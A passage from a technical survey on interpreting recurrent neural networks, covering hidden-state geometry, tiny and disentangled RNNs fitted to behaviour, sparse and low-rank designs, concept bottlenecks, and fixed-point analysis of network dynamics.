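On the flat torus above, this is the same everywhere. In their networks it varied from place to place, and the surface was curved, positively in some regions and negatively in others. (The total curvature of any torus is zero, so one that isn't flat must have regions of both kinds.)

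The two results can both be right. If the radius of the first circle of a flat torus varies slightly with the other angle, as $1 + 0.2\cos 2\varphi$, the surface becomes curved, but the plane for $\varphi$ tilts by at most 11 degrees, so the two planes still look nearly perpendicular. Cueva and colleagues tested the angles between planes, which is a coarser measure but probably a more useful one for someone who only wants to read the two angles on the torus with a linear probe.

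The geometry stayed stable during the delay, but then the network stretched the surface along the angle it was about to report and compressed it along the other. Pellegrino and Chadwick found a similar change in a network that received two inputs and a cue about which one to judge. The hidden state was at first about equally sensitive to both inputs, but by the time of the decision, changing the irrelevant input hardly affected the state. A probe for that input could succeed early in a trial and fail later, even though the network's weights had not changed.

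They also prove that if $m$ numbers are enough to describe a whole input sequence, the hidden states lie on a surface of at most $m + 1$ dimensions, with time as the extra one. Many neuroscience tasks have an $m$ of only 1 or 2, so the states of even a 1,000-unit network form a surface of two or three dimensions, though it may curve through more. In the two-input task, the network had plenty of room for units dedicated to each input but didn't develop them. The sensitivities of individual units to each input followed a roughly normal distribution, with no sign of a separate group for each input.

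### Data, width, architecture or task

The networks differ in so many ways that a comparison between them can only suggest causes.

| Networks | Width | Gates | Training data | Location of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues | 4,096 | Yes | 82 million reviews | One unit |
| Lakretz and colleagues | Two layers of 650 | Yes | Wikipedia text | Two units for long distances, many for short ones |
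| Csordás and colleagues, narrow | 48–64 | Yes | 1 million sequences | Shared directions at different scales |
| Csordás and colleagues, wide | 512–1,024 | Yes | 1 million sequences | A subspace for each position |
| Karuvally and colleagues | 128 | No | About 2.9 million sequences | Separate slots spread across units |
| Cueva and colleagues | 100 | No | Generated trials | Two nearly perpendicular planes |

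The best evidence on what makes a hidden state readable concerns width and task, because Csordás and colleagues varied each while keeping the training data fixed. Wider networks were easier to read and edit. They also had more weights, from about 25,000 at 64 units to 6.3 million at 1,024, so the networks with the most weights per training sequence were the most readable. A surplus of weights therefore does not in itself make a hidden state hard to read. Removing the feedback at a fixed width had nearly as large an effect as making the network many times wider.

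The evidence that gates help features line up with single units is only suggestive. Both networks with clear single-unit concepts had gates, and the wide GRUs used them to assign units to positions. But the narrow GRUs also had gates, and they stored everything along shared directions. None of these studies compared how well features lined up with units in networks with and without gates, trained on the same task and at the same width.

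The search methods also differed. The removal test for number units could only find single units, while the subspace search would have found a group of directions whether or not those directions lined up with units. The sentiment unit was noticed because it was unusually clear, and Radford and colleagues did not describe what most of the other units did. Published examples of such units probably overstate how often a concept has its own unit.

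Plentiful data is not enough to produce dedicated units. The networks of Karuvally and colleagues were trained on millions of sequences and still spread every value across their units. The object-memory networks had plenty of trials but little variety, with up to 3.6 million trials containing only eight different objects, two in each of four categories. These networks did much worse on new objects, and a decoder for "category" might have worked by recognising the two familiar objects in each one. The study did not examine how the networks represented new objects, which would have helped to test this possibility.

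None of these studies varied the number of training sequences on its own while measuring how readable the hidden states were. Radford and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples, but used them to train the classifier, not the network. The repeat task would be convenient for testing this. For instance, 512-unit GRUs could be trained on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 sequences, and the same probes and swaps applied to each. The comparison would have to include how well each network repeats new sequences, because a network that has only memorised its training set may have no general code for position, and a probe would then fail because the network never learned one.

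## Designing readable networks and describing their dynamics

The methods so far are meant to decode the hidden state of a trained network. A researcher can instead train a network that is easier to read, by restricting its units, its weights or the information it carries. A researcher can also leave a trained network unchanged and describe how its state moves from step to step, which doesn't require every unit to have a meaning.

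### One to four units

A very narrow network is easy to inspect because you can plot its whole hidden state. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted GRUs, often with only one to four units, to the choices of individual animals and people in six tasks. In one task, a monkey chose between two options that gave a reward 70% and 30% of the time, and the two probabilities swapped without warning. The network received the last choice and its outcome and predicted the next choice.

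In the three animal tasks, networks with two or four units predicted choices about as well as larger networks did, and better than every classical model of learning with the same number of variables. However, the networks needed more data than the classical models. A network with one or two units has 40–80 weights, whereas a classical model has 2–10 parameters. The networks outperformed the classical models only with 500–3,000 trials per subject, and did worse with fewer trials.

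For subjects with fewer trials, Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on all subjects' data, then trained a tiny network for each subject to match the large network's predicted probabilities. For the one mouse they show, this reduced the number of trials needed to beat the best classical model from 3,000 to 350. It also worked for people who had completed only 150–200 trials each, although the best networks then had 5–20 units. The method still needs plenty of data overall to train the large network, and each human dataset had more than 900 participants.

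In a one-unit network, the state amounts to the current preference between two options. Plotting the change in preference after each outcome against the current preference describes the network completely. In one monkey's network, unrewarded choices moved the preference towards indifference, as a standard learning model predicts. But the curves were not straight, so the learning rate depended on the current preference, which none of the classical models allowed.

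Ji-An and colleagues used an output layer in which each unit affects only one option's score, which helps because two units could otherwise hold a rotated mixture of two values. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. Adding this rule to a classical model made it predict almost as well as the network, which is good evidence that they had interpreted the network correctly. However, we can learn little about overparameterised networks from these ones, because they had far fewer weights than training examples.

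### A charge for information

A wider network can also end up with few active units if training charges for each one. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, built a network with five units in which each unit's value $z$ passes through a noisy channel between steps. The channel outputs a random number with mean $mz$ and variance $\sigma$. Training adjusts $m$ and $\sigma$, and the loss includes $\beta$ times

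$$\tfrac12\left(m^2 z^2 + \sigma - 1 - \ln \sigma\right).$$

A channel with $m = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ transmits nothing and incurs no penalty. If $z^2$ averages 1, a channel with $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$ incurs a penalty of 2.3 per step. At $\beta = 0.001$, the channel is worth using if it reduces the prediction loss by at least 0.0023 per choice. At $\beta = 0.03$, the reduction must be at least 0.069, a tenth of the loss from guessing between two options.

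This penalty alone doesn't separate features, because two features that need equal precision incur the same penalty whether they are rotated or on separate units. The separation comes from a second set of channels. Each unit has its own small network that computes its updates, and every input to that network also passes through a penalized channel.

Suppose a learner keeps one estimate of the left option's payoff and another of the right's. After a left choice, only the left estimate moves towards the reward, so its update requires only the last choice and reward. If two units held the sum and the difference of the estimates instead, each unit's update would also require the other unit's value, which would take two more channels. When Miller and colleagues trained their network on 500,000 simulated choices by such a learner, two of the five channels stayed open, and those units closely tracked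 the two estimates.

They also fitted the network to the choices of 20 rats. At $\beta = 0.001$ it predicted choices about as well as a tuned LSTM and slightly better than the best handmade model. For one rat, they compared what the units tracked at three stronger penalties:

| $\beta$ | Units in use | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | Seeking reward and repeating past choices, mixed together |
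| 0.01 | 2 | Mostly seeking reward (fast); repeating past choices (slow) |
| 0.003 | 3 | The same two, plus a very slow variable that changes how both of them update |

The strongest penalty produced a mixed unit because one unit incurred a smaller penalty than two. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder with too few latents merges correlated features. The number of concepts in the network therefore depends partly on $\beta$, and Miller and colleagues recommend fitting several copies at several values. They also expect the method to work only with relatively large datasets.

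Two later projects generated extra training data. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* describes a disentangled network trained first on simulated choices from a handcrafted model, and then on data from 41 people. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) generated training data from a flexible statistical model of people's responses, because experiments often yield too little data to train a recurrent network. Generated data contain only the patterns that the generating model captured, so a handcrafted model's assumptions could carry over to the network's units.

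### Sparse weights and separate experts

Restricting a network's weights is another way to make it more readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with very few non-zero weights. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. With less than 1% of the weights left, each unit received input from far fewer others, and the part of the network responsible for a given behaviour was much smaller.

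Sparser networks performed worse, but a larger sparse network could match a smaller one's performance and still be easier to interpret. Training sparse networks also takes substantially more computation than usual. The survey gives no single figure for the loss in accuracy and mentions no tests on small datasets.

The 100-unit network with 10 inputs shows why sparse weights might help in a recurrent network. If it stores the last ten values of each input by moving them from unit to unit, $W_h$ needs only 90 non-zero weights out of 10,000. Rotating the state of a linear network generally makes all 10,000 weights non-zero, so limiting the number of non-zero weights rules out most of the rotations that weight decay permits.

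Restricting activity in only one place can fail because the entanglement may move elsewhere. The same survey describes an activation function that multiplies each unit's input by its softmax share, which suppresses all but the strongest units. For example, inputs of 4 and 1 give outputs of 3.81 and 0.05. The weaker units still responded to several features, and a later layer could amplify them again by rescaling the activity.

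A *mixture of experts* splits a layer into parts called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each input. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extends the feedforward copying network to this design. With 20 dimensions for 100 sparse features, an undivided layer stored more features than it had dimensions, while the mixtures stored about one per dimension. In a smaller example with six dimensions in total, three experts stored 8 features and an undivided layer stored 10. But features in different experts could not interfere with each other.

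The mixtures had a reconstruction loss 0.03–0.08 higher than the undivided layer's, and the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues measured how much directions overlapped but not whether they aligned with units, so a feature could still spread across all the units of its expert. Their inputs were synthetic, so the results are a poor guide to small training sets. A recurrent version would also have to preserve an expert's stored information while the router selected other experts.

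### Naming the units in advance

A *concept bottleneck* fixes the meaning of one layer's units before training. Each unit is trained to match the labels for a named concept, and the network computes its output from those units alone. This need not reduce accuracy if the concepts cover everything the task requires. Otherwise, training favours networks whose concept units also carry the missing information, a problem called *leakage*.

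Suppose a network has to report whether both a light and a tone occurred, but we have labels only for the light. Each occurs in half of the sequences, independently of the other. If the "light" unit is always 0 or 1, the output can't be right more than 75% of the time. If the unit is instead 0 without the light, 0.8 with the light alone and 1 with both, a cut-off at 0.9 makes the output right every time. The unit still matches the light's labels perfectly with a cut-off at 0.5, and its $R^2$ for the light is 0.96. Both scores are high even though the unit now also carries information about the tone.

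Rounding the unit to 0 or 1 stops this leak and brings the accuracy back down to 75%. In a recurrent network, the rounding has to apply to everything that passes from one step to the next, because any ordinary units alongside the bottleneck could carry the tone. Labels are also necessary at every step, because a unit labelled only at the end of a sequence can hold anything before then.

This calculation shows that leakage can happen, but not how often it does. A bottleneck also doesn't solve the problem of having too little data. If a light and a tone always occur together, neither its labels nor a probe's can separate them.

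### One bit in a hundred units

We can understand some networks completely even though no unit has a job of its own. Take 100 tanh units that have to remember whether the last pulse was positive or negative. Give each unit a fixed sign $u_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, half of each, and choose the weights

$$W_h = \tfrac{2}{100}\,u u^\top, \qquad W_x = 3u .$$

Every recurrent weight is 0.02 or −0.02, and nothing in the matrix looks like a memory. Let $\kappa = u \cdot h / 100$, which is the average of the units after reversing the negative ones. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, unit $i$ has the value $u_i \tanh(2\kappa_{t-1} + 3x_t)$, and therefore

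$$\kappa_t = \tanh(2\kappa_{t-1} + 3x_t).$$

This one equation describes all 100 units exactly. Without input, the state stays constant when $\kappa = \tanh(2\kappa)$, which holds at 0 and about ±0.96. Each step multiplies a small deviation from one of these *fixed points* by $2(1-\kappa^2)$. At 0 the factor is 2, so deviations grow. At ±0.96 the factor is 0.17, so deviations shrink, and these two stable states store the bit.

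A pulse of −1 moves $\kappa$ from 0.96 to −0.80, and $\kappa$ then settles at −0.96 over the next steps. A pulse of −0.5 moves $\kappa$ only to 0.39, and it then returns to 0.96. Every unit carries the bit, and removing any one of them lowers $\kappa$ by only about 1%, so a search that removed units one at a time would find nothing.

### Finding the points where a network settles

A trained network doesn't come with such an equation, but we can search for its fixed points. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the black box*, introduced the standard method. Write one step of the network, with the input held constant, as $h_{t+1} = F(h_t)$. Starting from many different states, the researcher looks for states that minimise the squared speed

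$$q(h) = \lVert F(h) - h \rVert^2 .$$

The state is at a fixed point when its speed is zero, and near a *slow point* when its speed is very low. Near either kind of point, a small deviation $\delta$ from it becomes approximately $J\delta$ after one step, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at that point. Deviations shrink along eigenvectors of $J$ whose eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1 and grow along those whose eigenvalues have magnitude greater than 1. At the stable states of the one-bit network, $J$ has one eigenvalue of 0.17, and the other 99 are zero.

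Sussillo and Barak applied the method to networks trained to store three bits, to generate sine waves and to compute a moving average of two values. In each case they worked out the mechanism from the fixed and slow points and the network's behaviour near them. Three bits require eight stable states, one for each combination, but three directions are enough to tell those states apart.

Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, used this search to track how memory forms during training. Their 40-unit networks received a stream of random numbers and had to add the two numbers that a second input marked. In one network, accuracy barely changed for 120 passes through the training data. Then the slow points rearranged within a few passes, and accuracy jumped.

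In another network, the slow points also rearranged after about 800 passes, but the loss only spiked briefly and accuracy didn't improve. Accuracy improved with a second rearrangement, at around 2,500 passes. A large change in how a network stores its memories may therefore be hard to see in the loss curve. Haputhanthri and colleagues add that the numerical search can't fully distinguish fixed points from slow ones, which matters because a slow point eventually loses what it stores.

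### Networks that pass on only a few numbers

The one-bit network reduces to one equation because $W_h$ has *rank* one. A matrix of rank $r$ passes on only $r$ numbers about the old state, so $r$ variables describe the network's whole memory, whatever its width. A rank of 2 also reduces the number of recurrent weights in a network of width 100 from 10,000 to 400.

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained 100 rank-one networks on the addition task. Their example network solved it with a line of slow points from 0 to 2, one for each possible sum. Of the 100 networks, 97 reached an accuracy of at least 0.3, but that threshold is too low to show that restricting the rank does not reduce accuracy.

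A low rank reduces the number of variables but doesn't determine which combinations of them are meaningful. If we add a second sign pattern $v$ at right angles to $u$, so that $W_h = \tfrac{2}{100}(uu^\top + vv^\top)$, and let $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ be the averages along the two patterns, the network has four stable states, at $(\pm 0.96, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 0.96)$. The two bits are $\kappa_1 + \kappa_2$ and $\kappa_1 - \kappa_2$. Neither $\kappa_1$ nor $\kappa_2$ is itself a bit, because each is zero in half of the states.

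*A Disentangled Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Neural Connectivity and Dynamics* (2025) proposes a way to choose the variables. Its training method makes groups of variables independent of one another but lets variables within a group interact freely. (It shares the abbreviation DisRNN with the network of Miller and colleagues, but the methods are different.)

For a network that has already learned its task without a limit on rank, researchers can fit a small recurrent network to the large one. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* describes the procedure. It first compresses the large network's states to 30 numbers, which kept more than 99% of their variance in every network studied. It then trains the small network so that its states $x$ match the compressed states $z$ through a matrix $Q$ with perpendicular columns, and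 so that its outputs match the behaviour. The main terms of the loss are

$$\lVert o - \hat o \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert Qx - z \rVert^2 ,$$

where $o$ and $\hat o$ are the correct and fitted outputs, and a further term penalises large weights.

*Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* shows why fitting a small network to a large one is useful. The large networks had to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Their units responded to several task variables at once, and the structure responsible for the correct answers was not obvious from the weights. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) makes a related case for networks trained on this task and on a set of 11 others. A good fit doesn't prove that the large network works like the small one, so the small network's predictions need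 to be tested by editing the large one.

### From stable states to a finite-state machine

If a network uses only a few stable states, we can drop the numbers and write a *finite-state machine*, a list of states with a rule for where each input leads. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996) did this by sorting a recurrent network's hidden states into groups. For the one-bit network, the sign of $\kappa$ gives two groups:

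| Current state | Pulse of +1 | No pulse | Pulse of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |

The machine is always right for these three inputs, but it fails for weaker pulses. One pulse of −0.5 leaves a settled positive state positive, but a second pulse at the next step takes $\kappa$ from 0.39 to −0.61 and flips the bit. A rule that such pulses do nothing therefore fails, because the same input sends 0.39 and 0.96 to different groups even though they belong to the same one.

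A third state for "positive but weakened" would fix this case, but a continuous range of pulse sizes would need infinitely many states. The mistake is easy to miss with little data, because the two-state machine fits every sequence perfectly if none contains two weak pulses close together. The merged states in van Rossem and Saxe's parity network pass a stricter test, because all future outputs matched within each merged pair.

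A network can also produce discrete outputs without having separate stable states. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studies networks trained to imitate a hidden Markov model, which jumps at random between a few states. These networks produced their discrete outputs by moving continuously around an orbit. A finite-state machine could describe their behaviour well but misrepresent how they produce it.

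### Where the description breaks down

Networks can solve the same memory task with different dynamics. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) sorts networks into four types. The first has a stable state for each memory, and the second moves slowly along a surface around a single fixed point. The third follows a *limit cycle*, a closed loop of states, and the fourth combines a limit cycle with a stable fixed point. Noise can push the first type into the wrong stable state, whereas it pushes the second off the correct part of the slow surface.

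Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained about 80,000 networks to remember a cue during a delay. They identified two mechanisms, one based on slow points and the other on limit cycles. They also derived a critical learning rate, which depends on the length of the delay, above which the networks can't learn the task. An earlier version of the paper reports that the mechanism depends on the learning rate and the task, and that adding a period after the response could change it. Two networks with the same accuracy may therefore need different descriptions, so a researcher has to check each one.

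Some networks store nothing in fixed points. In a linear network trained on the k-delay task, the only fixed point without input is normally zero, where no trace of past inputs remains, so a list of fixed points would miss the network's memory. The matrix $J$ is still useful because it equals $W_h$, whose eigenvalues show how fast inputs rotate and fade.

High-dimensional memories are hard to study in practice because each extra bit doubles the number of stable states. Ten bits give 1,024 states, and finding them all would take about 7,700 starting points on average if the search reached each one equally often. Twenty bits would take about 15 million. Plots are also impractical beyond two or three variables. For networks with more than two units, Ji-An and colleagues used regression to fit a linear approximation of the updates, which can miss non-linear effects.

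A named concept may also match the state only approximately. Ji-An and colleagues examined a larger network trained to earn as much reward as possible and found that it behaved much like an ideal statistical learner with one variable. The ideal learner's next preference depends only on its current preference and the latest outcome, but the network's next preference also depended on earlier inputs, so "current preference" didn't capture its whole state.

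Other concepts have no counterpart in the state. After a pulse flips the bit in the 100-unit network, $\kappa$ comes within 0.0002 of its resting value in four steps. From then on, even slight noise would hide how long ago the pulse arrived. The equation for $\kappa$ describes the network completely, but it has no variable for "time since the last pulse", and a probe for that time would fail because the state no longer retains it.
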